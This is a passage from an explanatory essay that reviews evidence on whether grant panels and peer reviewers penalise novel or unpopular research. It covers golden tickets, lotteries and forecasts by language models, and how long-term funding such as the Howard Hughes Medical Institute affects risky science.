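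Even a real signal would deserve only moderate weight. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case with the signal and one without it to each group. If all three winners and none of the four losers have the signal, the estimated frequencies are 4 in 5 and 1 in 6. The likelihood ratio is 4.8, which would raise a 2% chance of success to about 9%. This assumes the cases are a fair sample of research bets, which they are not, because they were included for being famous.

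Fame also affects who counts as a contrarian. *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose* argues that celebrated contrarians are usually not real contrarians, because they needed a fairly powerful coalition to win and later exaggerated how weak they had been. If so, the winners in the table had more help than most supporters of an unpopular idea. Karikó, for example, had support from Weissman's grants.

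The biggest problem is that anyone filling in the table already knows how each bet turned out. Knowing that Karikó's change led to a vaccine makes it easy to describe hers as an answer and Lenat's as an evasion. People can also disagree about the outcome. Hanson's post lists Lenat among the contrarians who lost out on credit even though the world moved towards their views.

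## Whether reviewers and funders mark down novel work

Seven famous cases are too few to show how funders usually treat unusual ideas. Grant records cover thousands of ordinary proposals, and a few experiments have tested reviewers directly. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, reviewed 105 papers on how funders choose projects. Their strongest finding about how well the system works was a bias against innovative research, but they graded even that evidence as only suggestive. Larger studies have appeared since, but hardly any measure how many experts disbelieve an idea. Most measure *novelty* instead, because a computer can calculate it from references, keywords or text.

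### How to measure novelty

One way to measure a paper's novelty is to look at which journals it cites together. A paper that cites 20 journals contains 190 pairs of them. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) compared how often each pair occurs in the literature with how often it would occur by chance. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) explains that each pair gets a z-score, which is the actual count minus the count expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of the chance count. If chance would produce a pair 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the pair scores 6 if it appears 160 times and −4 if it appears 60 times. A higher median score means the paper is more conventional. A lower score at the tenth percentile, among the paper's more unusual pairs, means it is more novel.

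Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) count only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they give more weight to pairs that are further apart. Two journals are close if papers have tended to cite them alongside the same other journals. So the first paper to cite two particular heart journals together scores almost nothing, while the first to cite a heart journal and a geology journal together scores much more.

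Outsiders can rarely see the references in a grant proposal, so studies of proposals tend to measure novelty with keywords. Librarians label medical papers with Medical Subject Headings, a fixed set of more than 26,000 terms. A proposal with 12 headings contains 66 pairs of headings. If the headings in six of those pairs have never appeared together in PubMed, the proposal's novelty is 6/66, or 9%. Other researchers search titles and abstracts for words and phrases that nobody had used before. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, text measures of this kind are better than citation measures at predicting which papers won Nobel Prizes.

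All of these methods detect unfamiliar combinations, which may not be unpopular. PubMed includes a few papers on ulcers from 1943 to 1953 that mention bacteria, so a count of first-ever pairs might rate Warren and Marshall's idea as ordinary. In early 2020, almost any study of how the new coronavirus affected a particular organ would have produced a first-ever pair without being unpopular. Methods based on journal pairs also give high scores to work that crosses disciplines, which reviewers may dislike for other reasons, and counts of new words give high scores to any paper that coins a name. Ke and colleagues find that China now produces more than its share of unusual papers in materials science, chemistry and computer science, but it seems unlikely that most of its chemists reject their field's prevailing views.

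Novelty also differs from risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, which was very novel but fairly easy to test.

### What grant records show

The European Research Council (ERC) set out in 2007 to fund high-risk, high-gain research and reminded its panels of this aim, so it should be receptive to novel work. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analysed 8,688 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They had no access to the proposals or the reviewers' comments, so they looked at the applicants' publications from the previous five years. They classed an applicant as novel if at least one of those papers was among the most novel 1% in its field and year. About 14% of applicants qualified.

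Raw success rates showed little sign of a penalty for novelty. The penalty appeared only when Veugelers and colleagues compared applicants who were similar in number of publications, field, country and several other respects. People who publish a lot are more likely to have written at least one very novel paper, and probably also more likely to win grants, which would hide the penalty in the raw figures.

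Suppose an applicant with neither a very novel paper nor a highly cited one had a 10% chance of a grant, which is close to the ERC's average. By the study's estimates, a similar applicant with a very novel paper would have had about a 7% chance. One with a highly cited paper would have had about a 20% chance, but only about 15% if they also had a very novel paper.

The estimated penalty is larger for early-career applicants than for senior ones, but the difference is well within the margins of error. Franzoni and Veugelers add that early-career applicants at top institutions did not face the penalty. Panels may have treated affiliation with a good university as a reason to trust a young researcher with unusual work. In the journal version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) call the applicants' earlier work novel. The working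 paper had called it risky, but "novel" better describes what they measured.

A panel member advised applicants not to be "fooled by the ERC adage" about high risk and to remember feasibility. Some applicants seem to have learned this from rejection, since early-career applicants who failed in the second round produced less highly novel work afterwards. If other rejected researchers react similarly, a funder will receive fewer novel proposals, and its records will understate the effect of its decisions.

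Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, found that scientists who do novel research were more likely than others to apply to a Swiss funding programme, but they received lower ratings and won less often.

At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, reviewers score each proposal individually before a panel meets to recommend winners. Its records separate these two steps, which other records combine. Franzoni and Veugelers summarise a study by Feliciani and colleagues of ten years of the foundation's decisions. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same score and budget in the same call, against an average success rate of 21.4%.

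That is a modest penalty, too small to detect by sitting in on a few meetings. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since panel members may have noticed real problems that the scores didn't reflect.

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied a much larger set of records, 103,164 rounds of funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. All were R01 grants, the standard award for a scientist who runs an independent laboratory. Because rejected applications are not public, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at which existing grants the NIH renewed. It renewed 45% of them. They used the papers from each grant to measure in four ways how risky the work had been. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

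| Sign of risk | Fall in the renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points |
| A paper that later work cites without citing its predecessors | 11.1 points |
| Combinations of topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points |
| Combinations of topics that no other grantee in the same review group was proposing | 4.0 points |

The last sign is the closest to contrarian work and has the smallest penalty, but a topic that nobody else is proposing may just be neglected. By the first sign, a grant that led to one celebrated paper and one bad one counts as risky even if the bad one was merely careless. Azoulay and Greenblatt also can't tell whether a renewal was rejected or never requested, and they describe their results as correlations.

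In the same data, novelty raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it. This need not contradict the ERC result, because the two studies define novelty differently. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs of subject headings that had first appeared together anywhere within the previous three years, so a scientist who uses such pairs may just be keeping up with the field. Packalen and Bhattacharya, whose work Franzoni and Veugelers also review, dated the ideas in NIH-supported papers and found that the agency favoured ideas seven to ten years old over both newer and older ones. Whether a funder appears to penalise novelty therefore depends heavily on how novelty is defined.

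### Experiments on reviewers

Grant records show how funders spent real money over many years, but they are poor evidence of why, because novel proposals may differ from conventional ones in ways nobody recorded. An experimenter can remove some of this uncertainty by randomly assigning reviewers to proposals.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) used a grant competition at an American medical school to test whether reviewers mark down novel work. They collected 150 short proposals for research on a hormone-related disease and recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school, about a third of whom had published on the disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

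The researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest evaluators and the most distant. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the proposals' quality can't explain this difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws. If that is right, their lower scores may be more accurate, but they still put a proposal that happened to reach close experts at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Ranking the proposals by only their closest experts' scores moved them an average of about 32 places out of 150.

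Specialists are also the people a funder would normally ask about an unpopular idea in their field. Because they know the most about its defects, they will tend to score it low even if they have nothing against it.

Novelty had a larger estimated effect than closeness. Among proposals from inside the university, a straight-line fit put the most novel about 2.7 points below the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, though, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), found that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about seven places out of 150. Doubts about feasibility could account for less than half of the drop.

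Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, but they couldn't randomize how novel each proposal was. They controlled for the applicants' publications and citations, the subject and the length of the proposal, among other things, but they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse bets on average. The stakes were also low, with first-round prizes of $2,500 each, whereas losing an R01 grant can close a laboratory. And the reviewers didn't meet as a panel.

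The evaluators in this experiment were fairly united in marking down novel proposals, whose scores did not vary more than those of other proposals. This fits poorly with the popular explanation that committees reject novel work because it divides opinion and they want consensus.

When reviewers disagree about a project, discussion may further hurt its chances. Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, had 369 evaluators score 97 projects and then showed them other scores, some higher and some lower than their own. Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced their own by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite this asymmetry as one way committees may disadvantage projects that divide reviewers.

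Suppose, for example, that two reviewers give a project 8 and 4, for an average of 6. After they compare notes, the generous reviewer lowers their score by two points and the harsh one raises theirs by one, so the average falls to 5.5. Another project received 6 from both reviewers and stays at 6. The two projects were tied before the discussion, but now the uncontroversial one ranks higher.

Reviewers also seem to give risks more weight than strengths. In *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock reviews, a proposal's risks predicted its final scores more strongly than its strengths did. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress reports a similar result, with the limitation that the reviewers were not judging actual proposals. In real reviews, according to Franzoni and Veugelers, scores for a project's method count roughly twice as much as scores for its potential impact.

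Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists typically preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed. The preference was strongest among those who knew the subject best, and it weakened but did not disappear as budgets became tighter. They estimate that taking it into account would change one in ten marginal funding decisions at the NIH. If so, some of the caution in research funding comes from averaging reviewers' scores rather than from the reviewers themselves.

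The scoring form itself can hide a good long shot. Franzoni and Stephan (2023) point out that a single impact score mixes the size of a payoff with its probability, an argument Franzoni and Veugelers restate. Suppose project A has a 2% chance of a result worth 200, and project B has an 80% chance of a result worth 5. Both are worth 4 on average. A reviewer who multiplies correctly will give them the same score, and the funder won't be able to tell from it that only A could produce a breakthrough.

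This does no harm if the funder cares only about the average, but it matters if the funder wants some long shots among its grants. It also matters if A's payoff is really 2,000, because A is then worth ten times as much as B, and a scale from 1 to 6 may be too narrow to show the difference.

### What becomes of novel papers

Some of the caution might come from how slowly novel work gains recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers take longer than others to become highly cited and appear in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited. Novel papers also get more of their citations from other disciplines. An ERC panel reviews 100 to 200 applications in the first round, and its members are usually from one discipline. If they check a young applicant's citations, they will probably undervalue someone whose best paper is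 recent and novel.

The ERC penalty was about the same in both rounds, although Veugelers and colleagues had expected it to be stronger in the first, when panels rely most on publication records. Citation counts are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Uzzi and colleagues found that papers citing mostly conventional combinations of journals, plus a few unusual ones, were about twice as likely as average to be highly cited. Ke and colleagues reproduced the link between unusual combinations and impact in a different database of almost 38 million papers. The Uzzi finding fits the Boudreau experiment quite well, since evaluators there liked a little novelty but disliked a lot of it. It gives funders no reason to reward novelty scores for their own sake.

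Very few papers become famous after long neglect. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, found about 60 among some 450,000 papers published in 1980, or roughly one in 7,500. The figure depends on how long a paper must go unnoticed, and how famous it must then become, to count. A later analysis of 22 million papers found a continuous range of delays with no natural cut-off.

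These counts are only partly reassuring, because they leave out good papers that nobody rediscovered and projects that ended when a funder refused to pay for them.

### Whether the penalty is deserved

Reviewers may be right to mark down novel work, because it fails more often. Foster and colleagues studied papers on chemical relationships and found that papers exploring previously unstudied relationships were more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail. The extra rewards did not make up for the risk, at least for the researchers themselves. Franzoni and Veugelers, who would like funders to be bolder, accept that many novel proposals have no real potential. They say we don't yet know whether a process more open to novelty would fund more breakthroughs.

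If reviewers demand more from novel proposals than from conventional ones, the novel projects they fund should turn out unusually well. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, measured the novelty of 170,000 American grants by comparing the topics in each summary with those of recent grants. The most novel tenth produced about as many papers as the rest, and their papers were more likely to be among the most cited. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that when the NIH did renew riskier grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often. For one of the four signs of risk, this advantage reversed once they adjusted for the grant's earlier productivity.

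Reviewers being too hard on unusual work would explain both results, but an unbiased funder could produce them too. Suppose a funder backs every proposal worth at least 10. Conventional proposals are similar in value, so the winners are worth 10, 11 and 12. Novel proposals vary more, so the winners are worth 10, 15 and 20. The novel winners average 15 and the conventional ones 11, even though the funder applied the same standard to both. A fair test would compare only the proposals that barely won, and neither study could do that.

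Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that new investigators were penalized more for taking risks than established ones, and that the penalty was generally larger where the research was also novel. They argue that reviewers know least about the prospects of these projects, so there is most to learn by letting them continue. That is a good reason to tolerate risk there, but it doesn't prove that reviewers are biased. One disappointing paper should influence reviewers more when they know little about a scientist than when the scientist has thirty years of good results.

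The premature deaths of eminent scientists provide better evidence, because they have nothing to do with the merits of anyone's proposal. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Papers by their collaborators became less common, while papers by everyone else increased by about 8% compared with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. The additional papers drew on a different scientific literature, were more likely to come from people new to the field, and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

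Some good work was apparently not being done while the star was alive. The fields may have been ready for newcomers for other reasons, though the comparison with similar fields makes that less likely. Outsiders also aren't necessarily contrarians. A study of grant decisions might miss the lost work, because outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader and many may never have applied.

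To find out whether a penalty for novelty is too large, a funder could take novel and conventional proposals near its cut-off, draw lots to decide which to fund, and follow them all for ten or fifteen years. It would have to record failures as well as successes and judge them by something better than early citations. Even if novel projects led to breakthroughs twice as often as conventional ones, at 2% rather than 1%, the funder would need about 2,300 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total, about 4,600, is slightly more than the number of grants the ERC awarded in its first seven years.

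## Whether anyone can pick the winners in advance

Reviewers' caution about novel work would do less harm if somebody could tell which unpopular proposals deserved an exception. Some funders now issue golden tickets, which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Whether this is wise depends on how well reviewers' scores predict a project's results, which is hard to measure because funders usually see results only from the work they funded.

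### Judging a test by the people who passed it

To illustrate the problem, *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a test that the psychologist Thorndike developed for choosing trainee pilots. Among all applicants, the correlation between test scores and completing the training was 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the 13% with the best scores, it was only 0.18. The second correlation was lower because it excluded the people the test was best at screening out, not because the test had got worse.

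Grant panels have the same problem. In 2007 and 2008 the NIH funded 17% of about 39,000 applications for new R01 grants, and 97% of the funded applications had scores in the best 30%. After the review, staff also negotiated changes to projects and made deeper budget cuts to those with worse scores, so the funded project often differed from the one reviewers had read. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH office that manages peer review, which gave them a motive to explain away weak results, but the pilot figures support the same point independently.

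Selection can also create a misleading pattern. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications* and found that those with harsher reviews later got more citations, especially when reviewers had criticised a paper's novelty or central concepts. The journal had accepted all of these papers, so the finding doesn't show that fierce criticism is a sign of an important idea. A paper that is accepted despite severe criticism probably has other strengths, and the severely criticised papers that the journal rejected aren't in the data.

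A funder can get round the problem by paying for some proposals it would normally refuse. Researchers can also follow rejected work that went ahead anyway. This is difficult with grant proposals, because many refused projects never happen, but much easier with papers, which their authors can publish elsewhere.

### Panel scores and later success

The area under the curve, or AUC, is a common measure of how well scores separate good grants from bad. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful grant had a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

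*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer et al., 2015) reports an AUC of 0.52 for 6,873 grants from the US heart, lung and blood institute. It counts articles that were among the 10% most cited on their topic. Grants with better scores produced slightly more of these articles, but they also had larger budgets, and scores were unrelated to the number of top articles per million dollars.

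Danielle Li and Leila Agha were more positive about peer review in a 2015 paper on 137,215 NIH grants, which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints with notes. NIH scores are percentiles, and lower is better. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, previous grants and institution. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. Reviewers' scores apparently helped predict a grant's results beyond what the applicant's record could.

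Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) began the dispute with *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because few grants with worse scores would be funded today. The scores barely predicted which grants would earn above-median citations (AUC 0.54, where 0.5 is chance), and they explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

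Both results show much the same weak relationship. The average grant in Li and Agha's data had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations. Squaring that gives the share of variation the scores explain, roughly 0.6%. An agency that spends billions would benefit from 15% more citations, but the scores are little help to someone choosing between two good proposals. Fang and colleagues did narrow the range by leaving out the poorly scored grants, which is the problem in the pilot example, but a funder with money for only the best tenth or fifth has to choose within that range.

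Li and Agha also found that reviewers were best at predicting hits among the proposals they liked most. Grants with nearly perfect scores produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants scored around 10, a large difference given that the average grant produced 0.05 such papers. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. Reviewers will rarely give their best scores to an idea that most of them disbelieve.

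About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50 and were probably funded only because NIH staff overrode the ranking. These grants did better than expected from their scores. The staff may have seen promise that the panels missed, but they may also have had applicants fix some of the problems before funding them.

In 2009 an economic stimulus law gave the NIH extra money, and the agency spent some of it on proposals that had narrowly missed funding. Danthi and colleagues, as described by Wang (2026) in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found that 165 of these grants at the heart, lung and blood institute had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 that had met the usual standard. With only 165 grants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared grants across the whole agency and found that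 the stimulus projects had 13.8% less impact per dollar and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce an article in the top 5%. The gaps almost disappeared once they adjusted for factors such as team size and recent grant money.

The ordinary grants also varied more in their impact than the stimulus grants. If the panels had been turning away the boldest proposals, we would expect the opposite. But the stimulus grants went to near misses that reviewers had thought well of, so their results are a poor guide to how proposals that most reviewers considered hopeless would have done.

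### When two committees read the same paper

Scores can't predict much if they depend heavily on who gives them. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 25.9% of them, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026). At an acceptance rate of about 23%, this means that each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%.

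Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up the papers' citations. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

Grant reviewers often agree just as little. Two of the studies that Guthrie and colleagues reviewed put the reliability of a single reviewer at around 0.2, although two others found much better agreement. A reliability of 0.2 means, roughly, that a fifth of the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals, and the rest from differences between reviewers and from chance. Averaging helps, because individual errors partly cancel out. If one reviewer has reliability r, the mean of k reviewers has reliability

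k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual reviewers' scores is 0.2, the average of four reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.5. A golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal without the others' agreement, deliberately gives up this gain in reliability. That makes sense only if some of the disagreement between one reviewer and the others comes from something that reviewer knows and they don't.

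### Testing the lone supporter

Wang tested that idea on the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. The study covers 10,625 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving 2020 out of the main analysis because that year's scoring scale was unusual. Wang asked which of these papers the conference should have accepted with a few more places, and judged each choice by the papers' citations over two years compared with other submissions from the same year.

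Four rules ranked the rejected papers. The first used the mean score, which amounts to going further down the existing list. The second used the highest single score. The third used the variance of the scores, which put the papers reviewers disagreed on most at the top. The fourth, minority support, was meant to capture the strong support from one reviewer that a golden ticket acts on. It used the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, minus the gap that the panel's mean and size would predict. For example, a paper with scores of 8, 3, 3 and 3 has the same mean and panel size as one with 5, 4, 4 and 4, but minority support ranks it higher because its gap is 5 rather than 1.

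Wang compared each rule with a lottery among the same papers. These are the results when the number of extra places was 10% of the number of papers the conference had accepted:

| Rule | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Score variance | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Minority support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

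The panel mean therefore beat minority support by 7.75 points. Its gain over the lottery was larger when there were fewer extra places, reaching 10.7 points when they made up 1% of acceptances.

Wang treated two rules as practically equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference stayed within five points of zero. Minority support and the lottery met this standard with 10% extra places but not with 5%. Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, so it is less trustworthy than one fixed in advance.

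The highest score beat the lottery only because one very high score also raises the mean, and its advantage vanished after Wang adjusted for the mean. Wang found the same in a simpler comparison of 698 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair were from the same year and had the same mean score and number of reviewers, but only one had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. The papers with such a supporter were only 0.17 points ahead, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8.

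Selecting papers by score variance beat selecting them by minority support by 3 points, which is odd because a paper can have a high variance just because one reviewer hated it. Variance may have done better because a lone hostile reviewer is wrong more often than a lone enthusiast is right. We can't tell from Wang's data whether that explains the result, and neither rule clearly beat the lottery.

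This is the best direct evidence so far against trusting a lone supporter's score, but it has large gaps. Wang found later citations for only 70% of the rejected papers. Assigning low or average citation counts to the missing papers didn't change the pattern, but those papers could still include the lone supporters' best picks. The reviewers also had no golden tickets. A reviewer with a single ticket would have to choose one paper from the whole pile and might draw on knowledge that isn't reflected in a score.

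For unpopular bets, the biggest gap is that Wang measured average citation percentiles, so a paper that transforms its field can score no higher than 100. Suppose a rule selects 100 papers, of which two transform the field and the other 98 are at the 40th percentile, for an average of about 41. A rule that selects 100 forgettable papers at the 48th percentile would look about seven points better. Wang acknowledges that the results don't show how the rules perform in the extreme tail, which is where a golden ticket is supposed to help.

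### Why simulations favour golden tickets

*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes a golden ticket as a way to fund a proposal that a reviewer thinks exceptionally promising but fears others will overlook. Franzoni and Veugelers report that Feliciani and colleagues, who studied the Novo Nordisk Foundation's decisions, also simulated other ways of making them. In the simulations, golden tickets helped novel proposals avoid the penalty they suffer in panel meetings, and partial lotteries also helped in some cases.

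Feliciani and colleagues simulated which proposals get money, while Wang looked at how well the selected work did afterwards, so their results don't conflict. Golden tickets could let in more novel work even if the reviewers who use them can't tell which of it will succeed. A funder who only wants more variety could get some of it from a lottery, without needing good judges.

It is also unclear whether a divided panel is a sign of novelty. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over novel papers as over conventional ones, but also an experiment in which riskier mock proposals received more varied scores.

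### What happened to other rejected papers

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. The journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Journals of this kind reject nearly everything, so this is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it may seem. If they had accepted one in twelve of the eventually published papers at random, they would still have missed all of the top 14 about 30% of the time. Across the whole sample, papers that got better scores from reviewers later got more citations. The reviewers and editors had some ability to judge papers, but it apparently didn't extend to the very best ones.

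Huang searched 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 for papers that changed the direction of research. The main measure is the distance, on a map of citations, between the work a paper builds on and the work that later builds on it. A large distance suggests that the paper sent research somewhere new. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with this measure, and accepted papers did no better on it than rejected ones.

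That fits Wang's results if reviewers can recognise competent work that others will cite, but not work that will redirect a field. The measure is crude, though. It ranked a prize-winning paper on image generation in the bottom third because later work stayed close to the ideas that paper had built on.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) used rejected ICLR papers to check whether the conference was overlooking good work by outsiders. When a paper's scores leave the outcome in doubt, a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. Among papers with the same scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gap came from papers their authors had already posted online, where a chair could find out who wrote them.

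If the chairs had held outsiders to a higher standard, the outsiders' rejected papers should have done better later than other rejected papers with the same scores. Ibrahim and colleagues found no good evidence that they did. They suggest that the chairs may have used an institution's reputation as a guide to quality, which the conference's anonymity rules are meant to prevent. Either way, an obscure affiliation doesn't look like a useful sign of a neglected paper that will do well.

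### Forecasts by experts, markets and language models

Perhaps reviewers do badly because they are asked for a verdict rather than a forecast. The evidence on explicit forecasts is more encouraging, though it covers easier questions. In prediction markets, people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled bets on 103 published findings that other teams then tried to replicate. The markets correctly predicted the result for about 73% of them.

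Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to a funder's in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They tested whether language models and human experts could predict which of two ideas for solving the same AI problem would do better on standard benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a model they had trained on thousands of earlier pairs was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time, which is about chance. The model was right 77% of the time on the full set of published pairs and 64% of the time on unpublished ideas. Leading models without the special training did no better than chance, although much stronger ones have been released since.

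In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2025) showed models and experts two versions of an abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the original 81% of the time and the experts 63%.

Huang got a much worse result by giving a small OpenAI model from 2024 the title and abstract of each ICLR paper and asking it to rate how disruptive the paper would be. The ratings identified the most cited 2% of papers with an AUC of 0.42, worse than the 0.5 expected from chance. The test was slightly unfair because the model was rating disruption, not popularity. On a sample of 2,000 papers, its ratings correlated fairly well with those of four other models, so a funder who asked several models might mistake their agreement for accuracy.

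None of these tests singled out ideas that most experts expected to fail. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance on such ideas, because if 2% of them work, a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right 98% of the time and miss every winner. In a better test, experts would estimate each idea's chance of working before the experiments. Researchers would then keep only the ideas that most of the experts thought unlikely to work, and check whether any person or model could still pick out the successes. The test would also have to cover more than the next experiment, since a benchmark result may arrive within weeks but neural networks took decades to succeed.

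### How far these signals move the odds

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a signal five times as common among right bets as among wrong ones raised the chance of success from 2% to about 9%. The large studies of reviewers' scores have found no signal nearly that informative.

Fang and colleagues found an AUC of 0.54. If the scores of the more cited and less cited grants follow bell curves of equal width, about 53% of the more cited grants and 47% of the others are in the better-scored half, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If that ratio also held for breakthroughs, a score in the better half would raise a 2% chance of one to 2.2%. Li and Agha's figures for the most cited papers are somewhat better. A score ten points better went with about 28% more papers in the top 0.1%, and treating that as a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise 2% to 2.6%. Wang's best estimate is that a lone supporter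 adds almost no information once the panel's mean is known, at least about average citations.

Reviewers are probably more useful for screening out unsound proposals than for ranking sound ones. How much more is unknown, because a funder would have to pay for many unsound projects to find out. Still, the case for rejecting a proposal because a reviewer found a specific error is much stronger than the case for ranking the rest by small differences in score. Going down the panel's list is the rule with the most evidence behind it for a funder that has money for a few more projects and wants them to be good on average. But nobody has yet shown that any rule for choosing among rejected proposals is better than drawing lots when the funder wants a rare breakthrough.

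## Funding programmes designed to back unpopular research

A funder that can't tell which unpopular ideas will succeed can still change how it gives out money. Some funders have lengthened their grants, let one person decide what to fund, stopped requiring reviewers to agree, or paid for rival approaches in small steps. Few kept the records needed to check whether the work they backed did better as a result.

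### Long grants that forgive early failure

Mario Capecchi used NIH money awarded in 1980 to work on gene targeting, against the reviewers' wishes. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, explain that his application contained three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work, so the agency funded the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third, gene targeting. He put almost all his effort into gene targeting anyway. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had strong data by the time of renewal.

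The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, lets its scientists take this kind of gamble openly. It funds people rather than projects, and they can change direction whenever they like. In the mid-1990s a first appointment usually lasted five years, and anyone who lost it got two more years of funding while looking for other support. About 15% of investigators lost their appointments at the first review, and recent publications had no detectable effect on who did. About 28% of those remaining lost theirs at the second review, when publications did matter. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, paid for a specified project over three to five years, and a scientist with poor results could expect to lose it.

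Manso had already given a theoretical argument for the Hughes approach. Scientists whose pay or funding depends on quick results will tend to repeat what has worked before. A funder that wants them to explore should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. It should also commit in advance to keep funding them after a poor start, even if stopping would look sensible then.

To test this, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in similar fields and were funded mainly by the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes investigators on measures such as highly cited papers, NIH funding and career stage. Then they compared how the two groups' output changed.

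| Type of paper | Hughes investigators compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the most cited 5% | 55% more |
| Among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Flops, cited less than the scientist's previous worst | 35% more |

Azoulay and colleagues see the additional flops as a sign of risk-taking, since a programme that merely picked brilliant people should not produce more of them. But anyone who publishes more papers will probably have more flops. The study calculated its flop figure differently from its other figures. When it used the same method for papers and flops, it found 26% more papers and 31% more flops, so flops were hardly a larger share of the investigators' work. The rise in highly cited papers is much too big to be explained by the increase in output.

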